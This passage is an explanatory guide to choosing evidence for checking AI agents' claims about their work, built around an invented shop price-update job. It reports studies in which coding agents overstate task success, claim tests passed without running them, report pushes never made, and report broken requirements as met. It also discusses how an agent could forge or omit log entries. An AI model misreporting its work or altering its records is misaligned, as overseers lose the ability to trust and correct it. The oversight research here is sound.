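# Choosing what evidence to require from AI agents for each kind of action

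## Why an agent's report does not settle what it did

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, which let it run code, edit files, change a database, click through web pages or send messages. Programmers took up agents first. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled tool calls from its developer customers and found that nearly half were for software engineering. Most of what researchers know about agents' reports therefore comes from programming.

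The model inside an agent only produces text. The software around it, the harness, runs the tool calls that the model writes and returns the results. The harness can also save those calls and results in a record called the trace. The state is what the files, databases and settings the agent works on contain at a given moment. The overseer is the person or system that decides whether to accept the work. When the agent stops, it usually writes the overseer a report. A claim is any checkable statement in that report about what the agent did or achieved. Evidence is any record that bears on whether a claim is true.

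Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to enter a supplier's new prices in its product database. In one tool call, the agent sends a command that raises the price of a bag of coffee from 8.00 to 8.80, and the database returns a result showing that one row changed. The harness stores the command and the result in the trace, and the database now holds the new price. The agent then reports that it has updated the coffee price and that customers now see 8.80. The trace supports the first claim but not the second, because the agent never opened the shop's website, which could still be serving a stored copy of the old page. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a similar example, in which an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the database holds a reservation.

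### How the report became the main account

Agents now work for too long for most people to follow every step, so overseers rely on the agents' reports. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, its coding agent, measured by the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stretch was still about 45 seconds. For projects that run for days, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a method in which the agent keeps a progress file of current status, finished tasks and failed approaches, which each new session reads before it starts. A false entry in that file can mislead the next session, which has no memory of the work itself.

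*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked, reviewing its work afterwards instead. To save effort, many treated the agent's plan as a stand-in for what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. One developer insisted on reading and approving every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so the interviews show that these habits exist among heavy users but not how common they are.

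Approving actions one at a time is a weak substitute for watching the agent work. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users granted 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but in an experiment where one request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command, only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers refused it. Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default. Experienced users do still supervise the agent. Anthropic's earlier study found that they interrupt it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They step in when something looks wrong, so they have little reason to do so when the agent's report sounds confident.

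*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of their tool calls in 5,851 coding sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The sessions came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of real coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log them.

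That figure is not alarming in itself, because a summary has to leave things out. It is more troubling that the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more the sequence of steps in its report resembled the plan instead of the work. The measure is coarse, since it reduces every step to one of six types, but it suggests that a developer who relies on the plan may find that the report agrees with it precisely when both are wrong about what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count unsupported claims, using a language model as judge. The judge agreed with their hand coding on only 56 percent of 99 claims, mostly because it was too lenient toward the agent, and they drew no conclusion from its count.

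### How often reports contain unfaithful claims

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sought the same count with more human checking. It calls a claim unfaithful when the claim is false or the agent's own records do not support it. For dependable examples, it drew on an earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. The earlier study found 16,118 such episodes and classed 22.58 percent of them as inaccurate self-reporting. That share grew over time even as the overall rate of episodes fell.

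Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of these annotations and went back to the original SWE-chat transcripts. They kept a case only if a user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it. This left 395 claims from 297 cases. The researchers could not tell from the records what had gone wrong with 56 of the claims, and two of them independently sorted the other 339 into four categories.

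| Category | Claims | Share of the 339 | What went wrong (number of claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | Required work missing (110); a promised condition not handled (71); an intermediate result taken as proof that something works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | Wrong quantity (11); wrong account of an action (13); wrong result of a check (21) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Unsupported cause (25); incorrect technical rule (17) |
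| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Wrong source (3); wrong object (13); wrong version (12) |

Some claims fall under more than one heading, so the counts add up to more than 339.

The paper opens with a case in which a user reported that a program was failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create the tables at startup, and reported that this ensured the tables would exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent examined the routine itself only after the user objected. The routine was discarding every piece of the database instructions because each piece began with a comment. Anyone who inspected the changed lines would have found the agent's edit, but the claim that it solved the problem was false.

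In many of the other cases too, the agent did real work but made a false claim about it. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user had asked about. Another reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. A third created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from six to fourteen, but the directory held ten. The miscount did little harm, but the claim about the live service could have led someone to rely on a fix that was not yet running.

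The 69.3 percent is a share of admitted false or unsupported claims, not of reports. It probably overstates how much this category dominates, because the sample could include only claims that someone challenged. Users notice that a fix doesn't work as soon as they try it, but they may never challenge a wrong explanation or a misattributed test result.

To get an estimate that did not depend on complaints, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. After they excluded reports outside the study's scope, 435 remained. One researcher compared every claim with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They labeled a claim unfaithful only if they found contrary evidence or a specific assertion that went beyond the record; a missing test was not enough. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained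 at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The true share in this sample could be higher, because the 435 include reports with doubtful claims that nobody could settle. The share could also be quite different elsewhere, because the developers in SWE-chat are early adopters working on public code.

In the admitted cases, once a user had noticed the error, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent and tool time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long repairs raised the averages. The recorded minutes exclude users' reading and thinking time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90 percent of messages from other sessions, though some of that dissatisfaction was surely with the broken software rather than the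 report.

The researchers then built FaithDetector, a program that checks reports automatically. Guided by the categories above, it uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to pick out the claims in a report, compare each with the trace and return a verdict with the supporting excerpt. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06 percent and the simple request 80.42 percent on macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims and penalizes both misses and false alarms. FaithDetector caught 86.98 percent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 59.71 percent for the simple request. About one in eleven of the claims FaithDetector flagged was actually faithful.

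In one of those false alarms, an agent reported that installing some software packages had generated a particular file. The file had been absent beforehand, the installation had succeeded, and such installations normally create it, but the agent had not checked for it afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim and FaithDetector flagged it. Which was right depends on how much proof the overseer wants. The score also covers only the 2,356 claims that the annotators could settle from the records, and a detector that reads traces cannot supply evidence that nobody collected.

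### Three questions that a report blurs

When the shop's agent reports that it has updated the coffee price, the owner is likely to conclude that all is well with the price. That conclusion depends on three questions: whether the agent took the action, whether the action had the intended effect, and whether it was the right thing to do.

Agents sometimes report actions they did not take, and a complete trace can usually settle whether they took them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked agents' claims by hand and found one agent that reported pushing changes to a remote repository, though the session's log contained no push command. Another agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. An agent makes the same kind of error when it reports on a set of documents after skipping some of them.

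An action's effect is harder to establish because the action's own record seldom includes it. In the database case, the trace showed the edit but could not show that the tables worked, because nobody had started the program and looked. Someone has to inspect the state after the action. The shop's owner, for example, would have to load the product page. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for the error of claiming completion when the resulting state contradicts it. About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from reports were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. They point out that these are the claims a reader most needs to check and a log of actions is least able to confirm.

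Whether the action was right depends on what the overseer asked for and meant. Suppose the shop's owner had told the agent to leave discounted items alone, and the coffee was discounted that week. The database and website would both show 8.80, and every claim in the report would be true, but the agent would still have done the wrong thing. Someone would have to compare the change with the owner's instruction to find the error. In the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, agents violated an explicit instruction in 38.33 percent and misread what the developer wanted in 26.95 percent. One agent turned a request for a minimal database change into a full migration. In more than a quarter of the inaccurate self-reports, the agent had also broken a stated requirement and reported it as met.

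An agent can make any of these errors without meaning to deceive. Yang and colleagues tested claims by comparing them with records and did not consider motive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich concluded that the unsupported claims they examined mostly described a state the agent may well have believed it had reached. Training may be one cause. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that model developers reward correct code and responses that sound finished because honest reporting is harder to measure.

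An overseer deciding whether to accept work doesn't need to know whether a false report was a mistake or a deception, since the shop's customers see the wrong price either way. The difference matters more when the overseer chooses which records to trust, because a mistaken agent will usually leave a trace that exposes the mistake, while a deceptive one might also alter any record it could write to.

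## From an action to a claim that evidence can settle

An agent's report often combines several actions, and a record that settles a claim about one may be irrelevant to the others. Auditors of company accounts have the same difficulty. *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) evidence standard for auditors of US public companies, treats evidence as relevant only in relation to the assertion being tested. For example, a count of the stock in a warehouse shows that the goods exist but not that the company owns them. An overseer of agents must also start by breaking the job into pieces small enough to test.

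### A constructed job and five steps

The shop's price update, given here in full, is an invented example. The owner gives an agent a supplier's list of 120 new prices and asks it to apply them to every product that isn't on discount. The agent reads the list, edits the shop's pricing script, and changes 118 rows in the product database. It then turns on the new prices through the shop website's admin page. Finally, it emails 340 customers about the change, recommends dropping some products, and reports that all prices are up to date.

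The count of 118 would be right if exactly two of the listed products were on discount. But the agent could also have reached 118 by mistakenly skipping two products, so the owner cannot judge the work from the count.

An overseer can get from such a job to checkable claims in five steps:

1. Split the job into actions that can succeed or fail separately.
2. Ask what each action leaves behind, and where.
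3. Write the claim that matters about each action.
4. Name the records that would settle the claim, and who writes each of them.
5. Fix the decision rule before looking at the records: what they would have to contain for the claim to stand or fall.

Splitting the job usually produces fewer claims than the length of the trace suggests. *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) estimates that a typical on-screen office workflow takes 15 to 60 actions, of which one to three change anything. The rest are navigation and need their own claims only if it matters what the agent looked at.

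The overseer should take these steps before the agent starts. Nobody can copy the old prices once the agent has overwritten them, and an overseer who picks the decision rule after seeing the records may pick one that those records happen to satisfy. Agents also do things that nobody planned for, and for those the overseer has to rely on whatever records exist.

### What each kind of action leaves behind

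Several published schemes sort agents' actions by how easy they are to undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve classes by reversibility and consequence, from reading data to creating further agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026) puts reading a file or querying a database in a class of actions that leave the world unchanged. These rankings help an overseer decide what to allow, but they are a poor guide to what evidence to require, because both place reading at the harmless end and it is among the hardest actions to prove afterwards.

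*Cordon* (2026) comes closer to what an overseer needs. It separates results that return to the agent, local changes that software can roll back, and effects that become visible outside. The table below extends that idea to six classes, based on what someone could find after the agent finishes. A diff lists line by line what changed between two versions of a file, and a snapshot is a saved copy of state at one moment. A receipt is a record of an action, issued by the system that received the action. A raw input is the material the agent read, saved exactly as it was delivered.

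| Kind of action | In the shop's job | Suitable evidence | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a versioned file | Editing the pricing script | A diff and a fresh run of the tests | That the script works in cases nobody tested |
| Change to stored state | Changing 118 database rows | Snapshots from before and after the job | What customers see on the website |
| Action on a screen | Switching the new prices on | A screenshot taken after the action, and a separate look at the setting or the public page | From the screenshot alone: anything off the screen, or whether the change was saved |
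| Effect in someone else's system | Emailing 340 customers | Receipts from the mail service | That anyone read or understood the message |
| Reading that changes nothing | Reading the supplier's list | The raw input, and the content that tools returned to the agent | That the agent took in or used what it received |
| Judgment | Recommending products to drop | The recommendation with its inputs, reasons and stated limits | That the recommendation is right |

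When an action changes something, a trace mainly shows what the agent attempted. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested how much an overseer can confirm from a record of the attempt. Their agents changed settings on live test networks, where a router can accept a command without the intended route ever reaching its neighbors. Of 45 recorded command sequences, 32 produced the required network. A checker that read only the commands and their immediate results could not confirm any of the 32. A checker that queried the routers afterwards agreed with a separate evaluator in all 45 cases. The first checker was bound to fail because the command records contained no later observations, but an overseer who has only a record of accepted commands is in the same position.

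Screen actions have their own row because an overseer may see only screenshots of them. The switch on the admin page also changes stored state, and an overseer who can read the setting directly has better evidence than a picture of it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for edited text. A screen can show the new words, but someone has to read the file to learn whether the program saved them. A final screenshot may also show the wrong page. In an example from *SmartSnap* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), an agent fills in a table correctly and then returns to the home page, so its last screenshot doesn't show the table.

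Reading does not change files or databases, so the evidence has to come from what the tools returned. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts a file as touched only if a tool returned at least one line that appears in no other file under review. A filename or a command to open the file is not enough. This measure shows only that some of the file reached the agent. An agent that received only the first line of the supplier's list would count as having touched the file without seeing the other prices.

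A judgment leaves only the record that someone makes of it. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that the record should let a reader explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, derive it again and challenge it. If the shop's agent recommends dropping a tea, the record should give the sales figures it used, the cut-off it applied and what the figures don't show, such as whether regular customers come to the shop for that tea. Brandes separates the question of whether the record is sufficient from whether the decision is good, because a record can meet all these requirements even when the recommendation is bad.

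The same action can also lead to claims that need different evidence. A verifier is a program, model or person that checks claims against evidence. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built one that requires a specific source for each type of claim. A claim about a stored value must cite where it is stored. A claim that one event came before another must cite both events in the trace. A claim that the agent never used a certain tool must be checked against every recorded tool call, because a narrower search could miss a call to that tool.

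They tested it on 100 simulated personal-assistant jobs with 2,586 requirements, including 411 about how the agent did the work. Many of the steps covered by those 411 were not visible in the final state. Another verifier, which compared snapshots, scored 0.93 on requirements about outcomes and 0.88 on requirements about the process, on a scale that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The new verifier, which could also read the trace, scored 0.96 and 0.97. The two verifiers also differ in other ways, so the trace may not account for the whole gap.

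### Writing the claim

The claim "All prices are up to date" is too vague to check. It is unclear which prices it covers, which list they should match, at what time, and whether they are the prices in the database or on the website. The owner and the agent could look at the same records and disagree about whether the claim was true.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a claim auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the decision rule. The records must also be obtainable. A claim such as "our agent is safe" specifies none of the four, so it fails before anyone checks the records. They adapted the definition from professional assurance work, where a practitioner asks before accepting an engagement whether the criteria are suitable and the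 evidence is obtainable.

The shop's claim could then read: "At 18:00 on 2 November, the product database held the supplier's listed price for each of the 120 products on the list of 1 November, except that any product on discount when the job began still had its earlier price." Set out by the four elements, it looks like this:

| Element | Entry for the shop's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | The owner's instruction of 2 November: use the supplier's listed prices, but leave products on discount alone |
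| Actions and period | The prices of all 120 listed products, as they stood at 18:00 that day |
| Records and writers | The supplier's list, written by the supplier and saved by the harness on arrival; snapshots of prices and discounts from before the job and at 18:00, written by the database's export program |
| Decision rule | Supported if the records cover all 120 products and every price follows the instruction; contradicted if one price breaks it; otherwise undecidable |

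The new claim is narrower than the old one because it leaves out the 340 emails and the website, which needs its own claim and a different record. Zhao and colleagues accept the same loss of coverage when they rewrite a firm's statement that a person approves every external email, since their version covers only emails with attachments sent in one month. An overseer should therefore keep the original claim beside the rewritten one, so that nobody mistakes a verdict on the narrow claim for a verdict on the broad one.

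The time matters as much as the list. Zhang, Huang and Qiu require each piece of evidence to specify its source, the exact query, the condition for success and a rule for when the result is out of date. In one test, they broke a working network and then offered nine sets of observations from before the fault. A checker that looked only at the content of the observations accepted all nine, while checks that also compared them with the record of later changes rejected them all. If a second program had altered the shop's prices at 19:00, the 18:00 snapshot would still support the claim as written but would be weak evidence of what a customer would pay that evening.

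Some policies are hard to turn into a claim that evidence can settle. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a rule that the agent "discloses no identifying information". Checking it requires interpreting meaning, and no field in a log can supply that interpretation. They also say they have not tested their method, and the records in their worked case are invented for teaching. The definition is useful for finding what a claim lacks, but nobody has yet measured how many wrong verdicts it prevents.

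### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action in a group complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if authentic records establish that one of the actions broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in the group and that each one complied. Otherwise, it is undecidable, and the overseer names the missing record. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework, applied a similar rule to single actions, so a missing required field could leave an action undecided no matter what else the log contained.

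Showing that the claim is false takes less evidence than showing that it is true. Suppose the 18:00 snapshot shows the coffee at its old price of 8.00, the supplier's list gives 8.80, and the earlier snapshot shows no discount on coffee. The claim about all 120 prices is then false, whatever the other 119 prices are, and the overseer can stop checking even if half the remaining rows are missing.

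Now suppose that 119 prices are correct and the row for one tea is missing from the snapshot. The surviving records would be the same whether the database held the right price for that tea or the wrong one, so any decision rule based only on those records must give the same verdict in both cases. Since "supported" would be wrong in one case and "contradicted" in the other, a rule that never gives a false verdict must return "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues prove this for records in general, which is why support needs full coverage.

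Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, turn the same reasoning into a test for choosing records. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be any two ways a job could have gone, φ(τ) the evidence that would remain from each, and c(τ) whether the claim would be true. The evidence is sufficient for the claim when

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

Evidence settles a claim if, for any two histories that would leave that same evidence, the claim is true in both or false in both. An overseer can apply this test without calculation by trying to imagine a history in which the records are the same but the claim is false. Zhu and Chang applied it to 12 kinds of claim about simulated trades between buyer and seller agents. Transcripts and recorded outcomes together settled none of them, partly because the transcripts omitted the private value each buyer placed on the goods, which is needed to recompute the buyer's gain.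 Adding such details to the record of each trade settled six kinds of claim. Zhu and Chang's full format settled all 12, as they had designed it to do.

An overseer who checks only some of the shop's 120 prices can miss errors in the rest. *AS 1105* allows auditors to pick out items that look suspicious or large, but they cannot project the results to the items they left out. A random sample does permit an estimate of how common errors are, though it can easily miss a rare one. If one of the 120 prices is wrong, a random check of 20 will miss it five times out of six. Comparing all 120 by program takes almost no effort, and *AS 1105* gives easy automation as one reason to test every item.

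One violation disproves the claim that an agent followed a rule only if the record of that violation is reliable. Extra care is needed when the violation is a missing step. If the owner's policy required a person to approve every email, an email with no recorded approval would contradict the claim only if the approvals log was complete for that period. Supporting the claim is even harder when the agent writes the only log, because the agent could leave out the action that broke the rule.

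When a verdict is undecidable, someone must find more evidence or accept the doubt. Sun and colleagues let their verifier abstain when it could not settle a requirement. On tasks in Android phone apps, it decided 82 percent of attempts, and 95.1 percent of those decisions matched the official result. Sanayei and colleagues instead score an unsettled requirement as unmet and attach a note that evidence was missing. Either method works for an overseer who only has to accept or refuse the work. The difference between a contradicted claim and an undecidable one matters for repairs, because a contradicted claim about the coffee calls for a new price, while an undecidable one calls for a better snapshot.

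### Testing only what the evidence can show

Even a careful overseer will meet requirements that no available record covers. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for these cases. In its system, a coding agent writes a verifier for a task before seeing any attempt at it. The coding agent's instructions open with a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, such as the conversation and the database before and after the attempt. Every check must rest on something in that list. If nothing in the list can show whether a requirement holds, the coding agent must leave the requirement unchecked and say so, and it may not invent a substitute test. If comparing the state before and after can settle a requirement, that comparison overrides anything said by the agent being checked.

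A simulated bank task shows what can go wrong when a verifier relies on the conversation instead of the database. The bank's agent had to verify a customer's identity with a call that left an entry in the database. The researchers copied a correct run and removed that call, but kept the conversation, in which the customer gave a date of birth. A coding agent had written two verifiers, one with the Veritas instructions and one without. The verifier written without them accepted the date of birth as proof of verification and passed the altered run. The Veritas verifier looked for the database entry, found none and failed the run, as the official verdict required.

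In another task, an agent had to predict certain positions in protein sequences, and the coding agents writing the verifiers could not work out the right answer from the data they had. Verifiers from two other systems contained a guessed answer or a formula for guessing one, and they rejected the only correct solution. The Veritas verifiers accepted that solution because they tested only the format and whether each position held the right kind of amino acid. They could also accept a wrong answer that passed both tests. A pass from such a verifier covers only the requirements it tested, so the overseer also needs a list of the requirements it did not test.

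The measured benefit of the rule is modest. Zhang, Bai and colleagues scored verifiers by their agreement with official verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they removed the evidence list and its rules, the score on simulated customer-service tasks fell from 0.787 to 0.726. Repeat runs of two other configurations differed by 0.040 and 0.083, so chance could explain this drop. On software repairs the score fell from 0.741 to 0.579, mainly because more attempts received no verdict. The argument from identical records is a better reason to follow the rule, because no invented test can tell apart two histories that left the same evidence.

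Receipts can show that the mail service accepted the shop's 340 emails, but not that customers now know about the new prices. Under the rule, if the agent reports that they do, the owner should mark that claim as unchecked, even if every receipt is valid.

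## Who wrote the record and who could have forged it

A record that matches an agent's claim may still prove little, because the agent may have written both. Suppose the shop's agent saves a file listing 118 changed prices. If the database's export program had written that file, it would be good evidence of what the database held. But the agent could have written the same file without changing any prices, or while wrongly believing it had changed them all.

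Evidence is self-reported when the agent wrote or chose its content. An independent record comes from a system the agent cannot write to or alter. Evidence is forgeable if the agent could have produced or altered it without having taken the action. Forgeability depends on access, so an overseer can judge it by listing who can write to where the record is stored, without having to decide whether the agent is honest.

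### Six kinds of writer

| Writer | Example from the shop's job | Who could invent or alter it | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its report | "I updated 118 prices" | The agent | Anything the agent doesn't mention |
| The agent, in a saved file | A list of changed prices, or a screenshot the agent saved | The agent, and anyone else who can write to the folder | Anything the agent didn't save |
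| The harness | The trace of tool calls and results | Whoever runs the harness, and the agent if its tools can reach the stored trace | Actions by a route the harness doesn't record |
| A separate system in the same organization | The database's own change log | The database's administrators, and the agent if it has their rights | Changes made outside that database |
| The receiving service | The mail service's record of the 340 emails | The mail service | Emails sent through another service |
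| A third party | A price-comparison site's saved copy of the product page | That site | Pages it didn't copy, and anything that changed later |

Records further down the table are usually harder for the agent to forge, but the agent's permissions matter more than the record's place in the table. A change log is independent of an agent that can only edit prices, but not of one that logs in as the database's administrator. A record can also lose its independence on the way to the overseer. If the agent downloads the mail service's records and pastes them into its report, the owner is reading text that the agent wrote, and should fetch the records from the service directly. An agent can also make genuine evidence one-sided by selecting it, for example by taking ten screenshots and keeping only the one that looked right.

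The trace is the record most overseers have, and its grade varies the most. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agents with operating systems, in which a protected core, the kernel, writes the log of what programs do. But an agent's trace is often stored in files that the agent's tools can modify. A harness removes that weakness if it stores the trace where the agent can't modify it.

Even then, the trace can omit things without anyone intending it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the traces from several harnesses with a second log kept outside them. One harness, the widely used research program SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several calls in a single reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for one call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, it dropped replies for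 this reason or because a call was malformed, and the trace of each of those runs still looked complete.

Dai and colleagues also had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, looking for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. It found none. Three frameworks kept append-only logs, in which old entries can't be changed, but the framework itself wrote each log. A model from a second company repeated the review and also found no such record.

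A trace's independence depends on who has to be convinced. If the shop's owner runs the harness and the agent cannot alter the trace, the owner has good reason to rely on it. A customer in a dispute with the shop has less reason to, because the trace comes from the shop.

### Hard evidence and the screenshot problem

Another way to grade evidence is to ask whether a program can check it. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, call a record hard evidence for a property if a deterministic program can examine it and either accept or reject it. The program may consult outside reference data but not the agent's internal state. All other records, such as an agent's explanation of its reasoning, are soft evidence, because their value depends on whether the model wrote something correct. Ng and colleagues' examples of hard evidence are a repeated run of the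 tests, a comparison of database snapshots, a citation lookup and a comparison of screenshots.

They want harnesses to apply an evidence gate, a rule that work doesn't count as complete until the required hard evidence exists and has passed its check. Their audit of the public documentation of 12 agent systems found such a gate in two: GitHub's Copilot coding agent, whose gate depends largely on the tests that developers have set up, and OSWorld, a benchmark for testing agents rather than a product. Four more systems had partial gates. Most of the 12 already saved the material a gate would need, with 11 capturing tool outputs and nine capturing file changes. The audit covered only documented behavior, so some systems may have undocumented gates.

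The definition of hard evidence doesn't cover where the evidence came from. Suppose the shop's agent saves a screenshot of the product page with the coffee at 8.80. A program compares it with a reference image and accepts it, so it counts as hard evidence. But the program examined only the picture, which could be identical whether it came from the live website, a test copy of the site or the agent itself. If the harness had taken the screenshot and stored it where the agent couldn't write, the owner would know where it came from, even though the program's check would be the same.

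Ng and colleagues accept that hard evidence can be wrong, and give unreliable tests as an example. To guard against forgery, they link the records with hashes, so that a forger would have to defeat the verifier too. That would expose someone who swapped an image after it was logged, but not an image that was already misleading when it entered the log. Brandes found the same limit in records of decisions, where a false record passed every mechanical check, and concluded that only something outside the record can show whether it is true.

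An overseer therefore has to ask both whether a program can check the record and who could have written it. For example, no fixed program can determine what a customer's email complaining about the old coffee price proves, but if the email reached the owner directly, it may be better evidence about the website than the agent's screenshot.

### How hash chains and signatures work

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a different hash, and with a well-designed method it is impractical to find different data with the same hash. A hash chain uses this property to expose later changes to a log:

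1. The logger writes the first entry, "read the supplier's list", and calculates its hash.
2. It writes the second entry, "changed coffee from 8.00 to 8.80", and includes the first entry's hash in it. It then calculates a hash of the second entry, including the copied hash.
3. It continues in the same way, so every entry contains the hash of the one before.
4. A verifier later recalculates each hash and compares it with the copy in the next entry.

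The hash of entry i is hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where eᵢ is the entry's content and H is the hash function. If someone changes 8.80 to 8.00 in the second entry, its hash will no longer match the copy in the third.

The last entry in a hash chain has no successor to expose a change. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final entry. They closed the gap by combining the hashes of every 100 events into a single hash, called a Merkle root, which a verifier can use to check each event in the group. Someone with full control of the log could still prepare a second, internally consistent version. To catch that, their system publishes each group's hash on a public blockchain, where the log's owner cannot change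 it, so a second version would not match the published hashes. The whole system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible for most agents.

A digital signature is a string that the signer calculates from the entry with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that entry. If the agent can use the private key, a signed entry is no stronger evidence than the agent's own word. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a design in which a separate component handles each tool call and signs a receipt with a key that the agent doesn't hold. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output.

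These methods protect integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the logger wrote them, but they don't show that the entries are true. According to *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a hash supports the claim that an entry still matches an earlier version, a signature shows which key signed it, and an outside timestamp shows that the entry existed by a certain time.

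Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the chain's check because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

### Why a sealed log cannot show that nothing is missing

A log is complete if it contains every relevant event. *Auditable Agents* lists integrity as one of five separate conditions for auditing an agent, so a log can have integrity and still fail the other conditions. Missing events matter most for negative claims, such as "I changed nothing else" or "I never opened the customer list".

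Zhao and colleagues prove that a log written only by the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, cannot support such a claim. Suppose the only record of the shop's job is the agent's own log, which lists 118 price changes, and the agent truthfully claims "I changed nothing else." The log would be identical, including every hash and signature, if the agent had also rewritten a product description and not logged it. As with the tea missing from the snapshot, identical records must get the same verdict, so a rule that never gives a false verdict can never return "supported" from that log, even when the agent is telling the truth.

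The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, so it holds even for a log in which every entry is true. The proof also covers checkpoints, which are hashes that another party keeps of the entries it receives, because omitting an action leaves those hashes unchanged too. In an example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, a signed and chained log lists three emails and passes every check, while the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The gateway reveals the omission from the log but cannot show that the agent sent the fourth email, because other people could use the same account.

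Gupta makes the stronger claim that signed receipts prevent an agent from acting undetected, because every valid tool call has to pass through the signing component. That holds only if the agent has no other way to act. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system, since their recorder misses any action that bypasses it. They also warn that nobody can trust entries the computer writes after an attacker takes control of it.

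An overseer can still support a negative claim by limiting its scope and finding a record that covers everything within it. For example, someone can check "I changed nothing else in the product database" by copying the database before and after the job and comparing the two copies in full. Checking "I changed nothing else anywhere" would require a record for every place the agent could write to. If the shop's owner gives the agent access only to the product database, the wider claim becomes much easier to check, because the list of places is short.

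Auditors look for omissions by starting outside the company's books. According to *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish audit regulator IAASA's edition of the international standard on audit evidence, testing the debts a company recorded is not relevant to finding out whether it understated what it owes. The auditor should instead look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. For an agent, checking each logged action against outside records can reveal invented entries, but omissions can be found by starting from the outside records and looking for each event in the log.

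Brömme offers a simple measure for the second direction:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that ought to appear, and M is the number of those for which someone has found a valid record. If the owner's customer list has 340 names and the mail service has a matching email for 338 of them, C is 338/340, or 0.994, and two emails are missing. N has to come from outside the log, because otherwise an email missing from the log would be left out of both N and M. Even if C were 1, the agent could have emailed an unexpected 341st person, so C tests whether the agent did what it should have done but can't show that it did nothing else.

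### Measuring how much a record proves

The grades above put records in order, but they don't show how far an overseer's confidence should move. The likelihood ratio does. It compares how probable the record would be if the agent had done the work with how probable it would be if the agent had not:

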